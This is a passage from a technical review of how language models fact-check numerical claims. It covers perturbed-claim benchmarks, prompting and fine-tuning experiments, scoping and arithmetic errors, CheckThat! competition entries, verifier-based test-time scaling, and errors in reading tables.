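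A claim that the unemployment rate fell to "####" gives no value that the evidence could contradict. Aarnes and Setty label it false because it leaves out the number. "Not enough information" (NEI) would arguably fit better, but the prompt allowed only "true" and "false". One masked claim in *NumPert* was that state offices had bought more than "$#########" in vehicles. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the symbols a placeholder, found a figure of more than $11 million in the evidence, and answered "true".

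That answer is still an error if the checker's job is to certify only what the claim states, because Gemini filled in the missing part itself. Metropolitansky and Larson found similar errors, in which GPT-4o supplied a missing detail and then accepted the claim. But Gemini's answer is at most the weaker kind of false support, and it doesn't show that a model overlooks a wrong number.

Some claims with negated values are clearly false, and others are ambiguous. A claim that inflation was -2.9% is false if the evidence gives 2.9%. But if a claim says sales fell by "-4%", many readers would take the minus sign to repeat the word "fell". The models' written reasoning often treated the sign as a typo or a misplaced hyphen. The papers don't report how many of the negated claims can reasonably be read as true, so the 39% probably includes both real errors and reasonable interpretations.

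Some ordinary edits also have doubtful labels. The evidence for the range example above is that over 30 million people filed, so "over 10–15 million filed" is literally true, if oddly worded, yet it is labelled "false". Aarnes and Setty checked the edited claims in *NumPert* by hand and removed invalid ones, but this example suggests that some claims with "over" or "more than" could have the wrong label.

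Unless the prompt specifies how close a number must be to the evidence, the model decides which differences matter. One altered claim said that some states were getting more than $330,000 in federal aid per reported COVID-19 case, when the figure in the evidence was $300,000. Gemini detected the difference but classed it as minor and accepted the claim. That verdict would be wrong in an audit, but a journalist judging the claim's main point might agree with it. In contrast, Llama 3.3 rejected claims over simple rounding in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*.

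After these corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro still accepts about 10% of ordinary wrong values, and 14% of those written in words. Most of these errors are the stronger kind of false support, because the evidence contains a different figure. The rate is about 18% for Llama 3.3 70B and 30% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4 Pro wrongly rejects 22% of unedited true claims on the same test, so false rejection is its more common error.

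### Showing the model edited examples

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty added a warning to the prompt that the numbers in the evidence might not match the claim, followed by six short examples, one for each way of altering a number. One example claims that the Eiffel Tower is 351 metres tall and gives evidence that it is 330. Another gives the capacity of Wembley Stadium as "######". The correct answer is "false" in all six.

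| Model | Unedited true claims | Numeration | Negation | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84 → 79 | 59 → 74 | 43 → 76 | 16 → 68 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 86 → 71 | 78 → 90 | 34 → 74 | 12 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 → 82 | 84 → 85 | 55 → 75 | 26 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 72 → 63 | 83 → 87 | 59 → 88 | 17 → 26 |

The examples helped most with negated values and, for Qwen3, with masked values. Many of the original errors may therefore have come from a rule the prompt hadn't stated. Once the prompt stated that "######" counts as false, Qwen3 applied the rule far more often, though its ability to compare numbers hadn't changed.

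The prompt also increased false rejections. For Qwen3 with reasoning, acceptance of unedited true claims fell by 15 percentage points, although figures elsewhere in the paper imply a fall of about 8. Without reasoning, Qwen3 accepted 44% of the true claims rewritten as ranges, down from 62%. The prompt contains six false claims and no true ones, so some of the gains on altered claims may reflect a greater tendency to answer "false".

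The 2026 experiments show a similar trade-off with Qwen3-8B. Adding examples to the prompt raised its average on altered claims from 63% to 79% but lowered its acceptance of unedited true claims from 86% to 74%. The 79% and 74% figures count any answer from which software could extract a verdict. Elsewhere, the paper counts only answers in the required format, a rule that discarded 58% of the responses to the prompt with examples.

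A prompt with two ordinary examples, one true and one false, mostly made results worse. Llama 3.3's accuracy on unedited true claims rose from 87% to 92%, but its accuracy on numeration edits fell from 69% to 46%. The examples had made it more likely to answer "true" in general.

Aarnes and Setty also read the reasoning behind errors that disappeared when the prompt contained edited examples. One altered claim said that about 34,000 veterans had lost their health insurance because of a political decision, but the highest figure in the evidence was 23,000. Qwen3-32B repeated the evidence's figure 198 times and the claim's 135 times over nearly 7,000 tokens, and still reached the wrong verdict. With the edited examples, it identified the mismatch in about 200 tokens. Across the test, its reasoning was about twice as long when its verdict was wrong as when it was right. Long reasoning may be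 a useful warning sign, but it doesn't necessarily cause the errors, since harder claims could lead to both.

### Training on ordinary claims and on edited ones

The usual way to improve a small checker is to fine-tune it, or train it further on labelled claims. Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of unedited and edited QuanTemp claims. They kept all versions of a claim in the same part of the dataset, so no test claim was an edited copy of a training claim.

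Aarnes and Setty used QLoRA (Dettmers and Pagnoni, 2023), a method that reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. QLoRA compresses each number to four bits and keeps it fixed. For each selected matrix W, it adds two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. Aarnes and Setty gave B 32 columns and A 32 rows, so the two matrices together contain about 262,000. B starts as all zeros, so BA has no effect until training begins. Dettmers and Pagnoni used the method to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

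The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. "Rewritten true claims" are those whose numbers changed form but stayed correct.

| Model and training | Unedited true claims | Rewritten true claims | Claims made false, all six edits | Claims made false, four ordinary edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 86.4 | 84.9 | 62.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, unedited claims only | 95.8 | 95.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
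| Qwen3-8B, unedited and edited claims | 93.2 | 91.4 | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, edited claims only | 94.7 | 94.5 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, unedited and edited claims | 84.9 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no fine-tuning | 78.1 | 80.3 | 74.0 | 90.3 |

After training on unedited claims alone, Qwen3-8B accepted 96% of the true claims and 91% of their altered versions. The number had almost no effect on its verdict, probably because every true claim in the training data agrees with its evidence, so comparing the numbers never changes the answer. The model can do just as well by learning to tell whether an article reads like a confirmation or a correction, and editing the claim doesn't change the article. Aarnes and Setty similarly conclude that the training taught the model to confirm a claim's wording, but they don't explain what changed inside the model.

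An ordinary test would not reveal this fault, because the same model correctly judged 96% of unedited true claims and 97% of unedited false ones.

Adding edited claims to the training data removed the fault. The model now had to use the same evidence to reach different verdicts on two claims that differed only in a number. Unlike the prompt with examples, this training didn't make the model reject more true claims than it had before fine-tuning. Some of its improvement on true claims probably came from adapting to QuanTemp's articles, since training on unedited claims also raised that score.

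The comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro depends heavily on the disputed edits. The trained Qwen3-8B leads by 24 points across all six edits but by only 7 on the four ordinary ones. Qwen3-0.6B, with fewer than a tenth as many parameters, beats GPT-5.4 Pro by 14 points on all six but trails it by 6 on the ordinary ones. Its apparent lead comes from learning that masked and negated numbers count as false. GPT-5.4 Pro also had no training on QuanTemp, so the comparison is between a model trained for the task and a general one.

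#### Edits left out of training

If the trained models had learned to compare quantities in general, they should also handle kinds of edit they had never seen. Aarnes and Setty tested this by leaving one kind of edit out of training at a time. The table gives accuracy on each kind without fine-tuning, after training on the other five, and after training on all six. Where an edit has both false and true versions, the first figure is the share of false versions rejected and the second is the share of true versions accepted.

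| Edit | No fine-tuning | This edit left out | All edits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 70 / 87 | 62 / 93 | 96 / 91 |
| Approximation | 85 / 81 | 98 / 54 | 96 / 89 |
| Range | 82 / 85 | 95 / 66 | 96 / 93 |
| Random replacement | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| Negation | 27 | 67 | 98 |
| Masking | 9 | 13 | 100 |

A model trained without approximation still rejects 98% of the false approximations, but it also rejects 46% of the true ones. It seems to have learned to treat an unfamiliar "about" as a reason to answer "false". Ranges show the same effect. Aarnes and Setty call approximation redundant because of the 98% figure.

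For numeration, approximation and range, balanced accuracy was slightly lower after fine-tuning that left out the tested edit (78%, 76% and 81%) than with no fine-tuning (79%, 83% and 84%). So fine-tuning did not help the model tell right values from wrong ones when the wording of the edit was new. It did help with random replacement and negation, but those edits have no true versions, so the results can't show whether the model leaned towards "false" in general.

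Training on only one type of edit biased the model even more toward rejecting ranges. A model trained only on random replacements rejected 94% of the false ranges but accepted just 18% of the true ones.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why a narrow set of edits can do this. Suppose a text describes two children eating, and the edits in the training data make examples false only by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model can then learn to check only the verb and miss a later change from "two" to "three". Their analysis shows that the model can't distinguish a useful cue that the edits never change from an irrelevant one. In one experiment, a classifier trained on sentence pairs altered only by inserting words scored 55% on pairs altered by negation, while one trained on the same amount of unaltered data scored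 69%.

#### Near misses

Aarnes and Setty also grouped the edited claims by how far the new number was from the original. Qwen3-8B had the most trouble with small changes, and training on all six edits added the most points there.

| Distance from the original value | No fine-tuning | Trained | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 88.0 | 95.5 | 7.5 | 62% |
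| 10–25% | 90.1 | 98.6 | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25–50% | 94.1 | 99.4 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50–100% | 94.1 | 98.8 | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7 | 99.6 | 2.9 | 88% |

They take the larger gains on small changes as evidence that the model compares quantities, but the gains are also compatible with it having only learned to spot odd-looking edits. They argue that a model that had only learned this should have improved most where the new number was implausible. However, the model without fine-tuning already got 96.7% of the largest changes right, so it had little room to improve there. Training also removed a smaller share of the errors on the closest values than on any others (last column, calculated from their figures).

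Users should also expect lower accuracy than this on true claims that have been made false. About 70% of the edits that changed a value, by the dataset's counts, were made to claims that were already false, so the model could be right about them without noticing the change.

Near misses are also difficult for other trained checkers. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that finds false statements in LLM answers about finance. In a test of 50 claims with invented values within 5% of the truth, the system caught 71%. Most of the errors it missed were off by at most 0.3 percentage points, or by at most 2% for amounts of money. Adding numerical tolerance thresholds raised the share caught to 89%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 8 percentage points.

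#### Other datasets and missing answers

The trained model also did well on altered claims in Spanish, although its training claims were in English. It rejected 97% of true Spanish claims that had been altered to make them false, compared with 74% for the model without fine-tuning. The 74% figure is unreliable because that model gave a usable answer for only 175 of the 717 claims. If missing answers count as errors, its score is 18%.

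On edited AVeriTeC claims, the two models were about equally accurate when both answered. The main difference was that the model without fine-tuning gave no usable verdict on 281 of 750 items, while the fine-tuned one always answered.

Missing answers also affect the main QuanTemp results, because the accuracies leave them out. On true claims edited to be false, about 18% of answers are missing for Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting these as errors would lower Qwen3-8B's average across all six edits from 63% to about 52%. Whether that is fairer depends on how the checker is used, since a person can recheck a claim that has no verdict but may not notice a wrong verdict.

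Each result also comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points between training mixtures could be due to chance in training. The drop from 63% to 9% is far too large for that.

### When the evidence changes instead of the claim

All the experiments above changed the claim and kept the evidence the same. VitaminC contains Wikipedia sentences from before and after a revision, so it can be used to change the evidence and keep the claim the same. Aarnes and Setty selected 11,887 test items in which the revision changed a number. These include 5,227 pairs that match one claim with both versions of the sentence. A model gets a pair right only if it accepts the claim with one version and rejects it with the other, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

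| Qwen3-8B training | Accuracy | Pairs right | Pairs with false support | Pairs with false rejection | Accuracy on QuanTemp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 84.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | not given |
| QuanTemp, unedited and edited | 78.4 | 54.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 | 97.5 |
| VitaminC | 98.1 | 96.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 80.9 |
| Both | 98.3 | 97.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 98.2 |

The model trained on QuanTemp scored 13 points lower than the one without fine-tuning, and its rate of false support nearly quadrupled. In one error, it took "$24.9 million" as support for the false claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million".

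Aarnes and Setty found this pattern repeatedly when they read the pairs that only the trained model got wrong. The model checked whether the two numbers were roughly equal and ignored words such as "more than". That rule works on most of the edited QuanTemp claims, where a false number is usually some distance from the true one. Labels like the one on "over 10–15 million" may have encouraged this shortcut, because they reward the model for rejecting a bound that the true value satisfies.

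The rule fails on VitaminC partly because many of its claims give a limit instead of an exact amount. Schuster and colleagues told annotators to avoid copying exact values where possible and to write, for example, that there were "more than" some number of coronavirus cases. Otherwise, supported claims would have shared more words with their evidence than refuted ones, and a model could have used that overlap to guess the label.

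VitaminC's evidence is also shorter, with a median of 26 words, about a twentieth of QuanTemp's. The model without fine-tuning wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before each verdict, while the trained models gave only a label, so some of the loss may come from the missing reasoning. A prompt that told the QuanTemp-trained model to extract and compare the quantities step by step didn't bring the reasoning back, and lowered its share of correct pairs to 46%. A prompt that explained how to treat claims with "more than" raised it to 69%, still 15 points below the model without fine-tuning. Giving only a label also leaves users with no explanation to check.

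Training on VitaminC alone fixed the problem on that dataset but left the model at 81% accuracy on QuanTemp. Training on both datasets removed that loss in accuracy, and the model scored about 98% on each. The gain over the original model on VitaminC is smaller than it looks, because the original's 91.0% counts 704 missing answers as errors. It was right on 96.7% of the items it answered.

The jointly trained model had seen both kinds of change during training, so its scores don't show how it would handle other kinds. Aarnes and Setty warn that these results may not extend to unit conversions, date arithmetic or numbers in tables.

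## When a claim needs a calculation, what goes wrong?

Small checkers often choose a number for the wrong year, group or unit before they do any arithmetic. Smink (2026), in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, found such errors in 44.7% of the explanations that small open models wrote while checking numerical claims. A calculator can't correct these errors because it uses whatever figures it is given.

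### One claim, four steps

To check a claim that needs a calculation, a checker has to choose the right figures, match their units, periods and denominators, choose the operation, compute the result, and compare it with the claim.

Take the invented claim that a region's unemployment rate fell by a third between 2021 and 2024. The evidence contains these figures:

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People unemployed | 90,000 | 72,000 |
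| Labour force (people working or looking for work) | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Unemployment rate among under-25s | 16% | 12% |

1. **Figures.** The claim is about the whole region, so the checker needs the first two rows and not the third.
2. **Matching.** Each year's unemployed belong with the same year's labour force: 90,000 with 1,000,000, and 72,000 with 1,200,000.
3. **Operation.** "Fell by a third" describes a relative change, which is (old rate − new rate) / old rate.
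4. **Computing.** The rates are 9% and 6%, and (9 − 6) / 9 is 33.3%. The evidence supports the claim.

The third step is easy to get wrong. A fall from 9% to 6% is a fall of three percentage points, not 3%. The table shows what happens if the checker makes only one error.

| Step | Error | Fall it calculates | Verdict on the true claim | False claim it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | Uses the under-25 rates | 25% | Refuted | "Fell by a quarter" |
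| Matching | Divides both counts by the 2021 labour force, which makes the 2024 rate 7.2% | 20% | Refuted | "Fell by a fifth" |
| Operation | Subtracts the rates and reads three points as 3% | 3% | Refuted | "Fell by 3%" |
| Computing | Misplaces a decimal point and gets 0.6% for 2024 | 93% | Refuted | "Fell by more than 90%" |

When a checker miscalculates, its result rarely matches the figure in the claim, so errors on exact claims should mostly make it reject true ones. But it will accept a false claim that rests on the same mistake. If unemployment fell by three percentage points and a politician says it fell by 3%, a checker that also confuses percentage points with percent will agree.

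Vaguer claims hide these errors. If the claim were that the rate fell by more than a tenth, three of the four mistakes would still lead to the correct verdict, "supported". A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the checker calculated correctly.

Real claims can combine several of these difficulties. QuanTemp, the dataset of real numerical claims, includes the claim that unemployment in Ohio is 7.2%, but over 10% when people who have stopped looking for work are counted. Those people must be added to both the unemployed and the labour force. The rate reaches 10% when about 3.1 of them are added for every 100 people already in the labour force. A checker that added them only to the unemployed would calculate 2.8 instead.

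### Numbers attached to the wrong thing

Smink's master's thesis at Delft defines a numerical scoping error as tying a quantity to the wrong referent, time-frame, unit, population, condition or source. This definition covers roughly the first two steps above. Smink tested versions of Qwen (7 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion) trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The models checked claims from QuanTemp and answered questions from FinQA, a dataset about company finances in which most answers are numbers.

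| Task | Explanations with a scoping error | Share of those errors that contributed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking numerical claims | 44.7% | 35.3% |
| Answering numerical questions | 26.8% | 81.8% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that scoping errors contributed to a wrong verdict in about 16% of the fact-checks and a wrong answer to about 22% of the questions, assuming one error per affected explanation. Scoping errors were more common in fact-checking but less likely to contribute to a wrong result, probably because a label is easier to get right by luck than a number.

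Smink also gives examples of failures at later steps. In one explanation, the model found the right values but misjudged which was larger. In another, it recalled the wrong formula and then made an arithmetic error. In a third, it reasoned correctly but drew a conclusion that contradicted its reasoning.

Smink used a larger model to find scoping errors. The model listed every number in an explanation and labeled it as copied from the evidence, worked out from other numbers, or recalled from memory. It then checked whether each number referred to the right thing, giving more weight to the numbers that mattered most to the answer. Its judgments agreed moderately with those of human annotators. Smaller models trained on its output ran about 212 times faster.

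Accuracy improved only modestly when Smink used these judgments to choose among several explanations of the same claim or question. The judgments helped most when combined with a separate estimate of whether the answer was correct. This is plausible because an explanation can describe every number correctly and still use the wrong operation or omit a necessary figure.

### Scores on real numerical claims

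Scores on numerical claims measure more than calculation. *NUMTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the QuanTemp paper, sorts the dataset into four types. The table gives macro-F1 for two old models, both using retrieved evidence. FinQA-RoBERTa-Large is a small classifier trained on financial questions and then fine-tuned on QuanTemp. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given only a few examples in its prompt.

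| Type | Example | Share of dataset | False claims in test set | FinQA-RoBERTa-Large | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The Ohio unemployment claim | 47% | 51% | 57.0 | 48.3 |
| Comparison | One safety body recorded 20 times more vaccine reactions than another | 11% | 33% | 52.5 | 45.8 |
| Interval | Average homeowners in Austin pay $1,300 to $1,400 towards school districts elsewhere | 15% | 63% | 56.5 | 43.4 |
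| Temporal | The 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of an Aerosmith song | 27% | 74% | 60.3 | 42.9 |

The *Young Frankenstein* claim contains a date but needs no arithmetic. Checking the Austin claim may only require finding the right figure. A model can therefore do well on much of QuanTemp without calculating. Its errors can also come from finding the wrong document.

The types also differ in their mix of labels. Temporal claims are mostly false, which makes them easier for a checker that tends to answer "false". The shares of false claims in the table are calculated from the scores of a program that always gives that answer. The sorting into types is approximate, since human reviewers agreed with the assigned type for only 199 of 250 claims.

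Comparison claims are difficult partly because the right evidence is hard to find. A classifier scored 40.7 on them when the original claim was used to search for evidence and 53.6 when sub-questions were used, the largest gain for any claim type. Better evidence helps a checker find the right figures but doesn't improve its arithmetic, and V and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't do numerical reasoning directly.

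#### The 2025 competition

CheckThat! is an annual fact-checking competition. Its 2025 numerical task used QuanTemp for training and had a new English test set of 3,656 claims. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports results for ten English entries.

A team from the French laboratory LIS won with a macro-F1 of 59.5, ahead of TIFIN with 55.7 and DS@GT with 52.1. The last-placed team scored 25.57, the same as a program that answers "false" to every claim. Only LIS beat the best result in the original QuanTemp paper, and its lead wasn't statistically significant.

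*LIS at CheckThat! 2025* (Le, Badache and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote three questions about each claim, and a search model found one passage for each question. A fine-tuned version of Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) then gave the verdict. In the published example, the fine-tuned model outputs only a label, so it has to do any calculation without writing down the steps.

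| System | Test set | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA-RoBERTa-Large | QuanTemp, 2024 | 49.7 | 77.9 | 47.3 | 58.3 |
| LIS, first place | CheckThat! 2025 | 63.3 | 82.8 | 32.5 | 59.5 |
| ClaimIQ, ninth place | CheckThat! 2025 | 23.2 | 72.6 | 31.5 | 42.4 |

The 2025 entries did worst on conflicting claims, except for ClaimIQ, which did worst on true ones. "Conflicting" covers ratings such as half true, exaggerated and missing context, so a checker can calculate correctly and still miss what makes the claim misleading. The LIS prompt also doesn't clearly distinguish "conflicting" from "false". The model is supposed to answer "false" if the evidence is insufficient, and "conflicting" if it is incomplete or inconclusive.

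The same system scored 96.2 in Arabic, where the task had no "conflicting" label, and 50.3 in Spanish, where it did. The missing label can't fully explain the Arabic score, because the runner-up scored only 63.5 with the same two labels. V and colleagues credit better search and fine-tuning.

High scores during development didn't always carry over to test data. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on full documents and reported a macro-F1 of 94.5 on claims held back from training, though their scores for the three labels average 88.4. The model scored 42.4 on the competition's test set, only about two points more than it did without fine-tuning. They suspect that it had learned patterns specific to the first dataset. In an early look at its errors, they found problems with numerical reasoning, ambiguous evidence and missing facts,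 but they don't report how common each was.

Hazarika, Devadiga and colleagues (2025), in *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025*, tested open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters as direct checkers. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest macro-F1, 49, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 43 with the same settings. Longer explanations did not reliably help either. Scores ranged from 36 to 49 with explanations of 20 to 30 words, and from 32 to 45 with explanations of 100 to 120 words.

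### Reasoning drift

One possible reason is that a model can start with sound reasoning and then abandon it because it misreads other evidence or gives too much weight to a minor part of the claim. *Think Right, Not More* calls this reasoning drift. It can happen in short explanations as well as long ones.

One claim was that Kenyans abroad sent home a record sum of over 400 billion Kenyan shillings in 2021. One passage gave that figure, and another gave $3,718 million. The two amounts are equal at about 107.6 shillings to the dollar, slightly below the average rate that year. The model treated them as different amounts and called the claim conflicting.

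To estimate how common drift is, the researchers sampled explanations for 100 QuanTemp claims. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each showed drift, and two volunteers who checked its judgments found them right 69% of the time. After corrections, about 34% of the claims showed drift, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. Drift can also occur without a calculation. In another example, the model doubted a correct claim about the Republican Party's 1956 platform because one passage described a similar promise from 1928.

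#### Ten explanations and a verifier

The proposed remedy is test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each claim after training. The model writes up to ten explanations, with some randomness so that they differ. A second model, the verifier, scores them, and the system uses the verdict from the highest-scoring explanation.

The researchers built the verifier from Llama 3.2 3B. They sampled explanations for QuanTemp's training claims and marked each one z = 1 if its verdict was correct and z = 0 if not. The verifier gives an explanation a score s between 0 and 1, and training reduces the loss

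−[z log s + (1 − z) log(1 − s)]

When the verifier gives an explanation a score of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the verdict was correct and 2.30 if it was wrong, so training discourages confident mistakes. But an explanation counts as good whenever its verdict is correct, even if it got there through faulty arithmetic.

To save time, an adaptive version predicts which claims are complex and writes several explanations for each of those, but only one for each simple claim. The table shows F1 scores on QuanTemp with retrieved evidence.

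| Model and method | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one explanation | 33.5 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, majority vote of ten | 34.9 | 68.6 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verifier chooses from ten | 44.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive | 44.3 | 73.5 | 43.9 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one explanation | 40.7 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
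| GPT-4o-mini, majority vote of ten | 29.7 | 63.2 | 42.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, verifier chooses from ten | 26.3 | 74.8 | 46.5 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, adaptive | 36.2 | 72.6 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

The adaptive version raised Llama's score by 9 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 4. GPT-4o-mini got worse on true claims, so its gain came from the other two labels. The paper's headline improvement of 18.8% is relative and matches Llama's rise from 44.8 to 53.2 when the verifier chose from ten explanations for every claim.

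Most of Llama's gain came from the first few explanations. It scored 50.6 with three and 51.5 with five. Voting helped little because the model often repeated the same mistake. On the claim about the 1956 platform, nine of ten explanations reached the wrong verdict, and the verifier picked the one that reached the right verdict.

The adaptive version ran 1.8 times faster than writing ten explanations for every claim. If running time is proportional to the number of explanations, it still takes about five or six times as long as producing a single answer. Llama still scored below the 58.3 that the much smaller FinQA-RoBERTa-Large reached on the same dataset in 2024.

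If the verifier had always picked a correct verdict when one was available, Llama would have scored 72.9. This ceiling doesn't show how often the model reasoned correctly, because a program guessing at random among three labels would pick the right one at least once in ten tries 98% of the time.

A system can also choose a better explanation without doing the missing calculation. In the winning explanation for the Kenyan claim, the model mentioned minor variations in wording and units but never converted dollars to shillings. It reached the correct verdict by relying on the matching passage.

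#### The 2026 competition

The next CheckThat! competition adopted this method. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer et al., 2026) describes a task in which teams receive claims, evidence and explanations. The training data includes 20 explanations per claim, written by GPT-4o-mini. Each team's system ranks the explanations and takes its verdict from the top ones.

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* describes two systems that Sinha and Shrestha (2026) entered. One is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained for mathematics. The other counts words, character sequences and shared numbers, and does no arithmetic. The last column, Recall@5, is the share of explanations with the correct verdict that the system placed in its top five.

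| System, English test set | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.4 | 88.8 | 12.7 | 59.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with claims split into parts | 64.7 | 89.3 | 13.3 | 55.8 | 23.6 |
| Word and number counts | 70.4 | 87.9 | 18.0 | 58.8 | 22.2 |

Recall@5 looks low partly because it counts only the top five explanations, even when more than five are good. If 15 of 20 explanations reach the correct verdict, a perfect ranking finds only 5 of the 15 and scores 33%.

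The two systems have nearly the same macro-F1. The mathematical model's three label scores average 58.0, not 59.0, which would put it slightly behind. Both systems choose among GPT-4o-mini's explanations, so GPT-4o-mini may already have done some calculation, but choosing among the explanations apparently required little mathematical skill. Sinha and Shrestha describe the mathematical model's input as the claim combined with the explanation's verdict. If the model received nothing else, it couldn't check the calculation and may have learned which claims sound false.

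Splitting a claim into at most two parts mainly hurt performance on true claims, where F1 fell by almost 8 points. This fits the earlier finding that extra checks can make a system too strict, although this system averaged the parts' scores rather than requiring every part to pass.

### What code can repair

Language models can get digits wrong when adding because they write numbers from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The sum 48,617 + 51,382 is 99,999. If the last digit of the second number is 5 instead of 2, the sum is 100,002, and every digit of the answer changes. A model that writes the answer immediately has to work out all the carries before it produces the first digit. Many models also process long numbers in chunks of several digits, which makes it harder to line up the columns. Writing out the intermediate steps helps because the model can record each carry.

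If the model writes a short program instead, the computer does the arithmetic. For the unemployment claim, the program could be:

```
old = 90000 / 1000000
new = 72000 / 1200000
fall = (old - new) / old
```

This gives 0.333. If the model puts 1,000,000 in the second line, the program gives 0.2 without warning. It also runs normally if the model enters the under-25 rates or only subtracts in the last line. Code therefore prevents most errors in the fourth step but not in the first three. A program can catch some mismatches if it stores a unit and a year with each number, but the model still has to record them correctly.

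A fact checker that uses a program can still make arithmetic errors. ProgramFC's programs, for example, pass individual questions to a language model, which can get a number wrong.

Running code also doesn't settle what a vague claim means. Someone who says "unemployment fell by a third" could mean the rate, which fell by a third, or the number of unemployed people, which fell by a fifth. The program can calculate both, but the checker has to choose between them and decide how much rounding to accept.

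Code helps more when the model's arithmetic is weaker. Suppose each of the first three steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the model computes correctly 80% of the time, it gets all four steps right on 69% of claims, and perfect arithmetic would raise this to 86%. If it already computes correctly 99% of the time, perfect arithmetic would add less than one percentage point.

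Small models have the most to gain, as ClaimTrace's frequent arithmetic errors suggest. Smink studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the competition entries and test-time scaling experiments used open models with up to 70 billion or older commercial ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Frontier models of late 2026 can prove research-level theorems, so we can't infer much about their arithmetic from the failures of these smaller models.

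A model that is good at mathematics can still pick the wrong year or population from a document. In Sánchez's audit, GPT-5.6 Sol missed some financial questions even when given only the relevant files, though the audit doesn't separate errors in finding figures from errors in computing with them.

An experiment could separate the steps by testing a model on the same claims under three conditions: with the full evidence, with only the correct figures and formula, and with those plus a calculator. The improvement from the first condition to the second would measure errors in choosing and matching figures and in selecting the operation. Any further improvement with the calculator would measure arithmetic errors.

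## Why do tables cause errors?

A table puts many similar values side by side, and a claim about it often depends on several of them, so a checker can easily read the wrong cell or skip one. But misreadings explain only some of the wrong verdicts. When Qwen3-8B checked claims from SciTab, the dataset of computer science tables, misreadings were detected in only about a fifth of its wrong verdicts.

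### From cells to a verdict

Take the invented claim that system A beats system B on every test. Higher scores are better.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.2 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 88.1 |
| A-small | 78.4 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| B | 79.6 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

The checker has to find the rows for A and B and the columns with test scores, read eight cells, and compare them in four pairs. A does worse than B on Test 3, so the claim is false.

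A checker can make two kinds of error while reading a table. It can cite the wrong value for a cell, often one from a neighbouring row or column, or it can omit a cell that the claim depends on.

| Error | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | A loses on Test 3 | Refuted (correct) |
| Wrong citation: takes A's Test 3 score from the A-small row (71.3) | A seems to win all four | Supported (wrong) |
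| Omission: skips Test 3 | A wins the three tests compared | Supported (wrong) |
| Wrong citation: reads B's Test 1 score as 76.9 | A still loses on Test 3 | Refuted (correct) |

A fact checker that leaves out a test can wrongly support a claim that A wins "every" test, but the omission can't make it wrongly reject the claim, because leaving out a test can't create a counterexample. For a claim that A wins "at least one" test, an omission can cause false rejection but not false support. A wrong citation can cause either error.

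The risk of error grows with the number of cells a checker has to read. If it reads each cell correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it reads eight cells without error 92% of the time. To check that A has the best score on all four tests in a table of ten systems, it would have to read 40 cells, and it would read them all correctly only 67% of the time.

A checker can also read every cell correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B checked the statement that everyone with hypertension in a table was over 40. The model reported that no row violated the statement, then returned "false".

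### Misreadings behind correct verdicts

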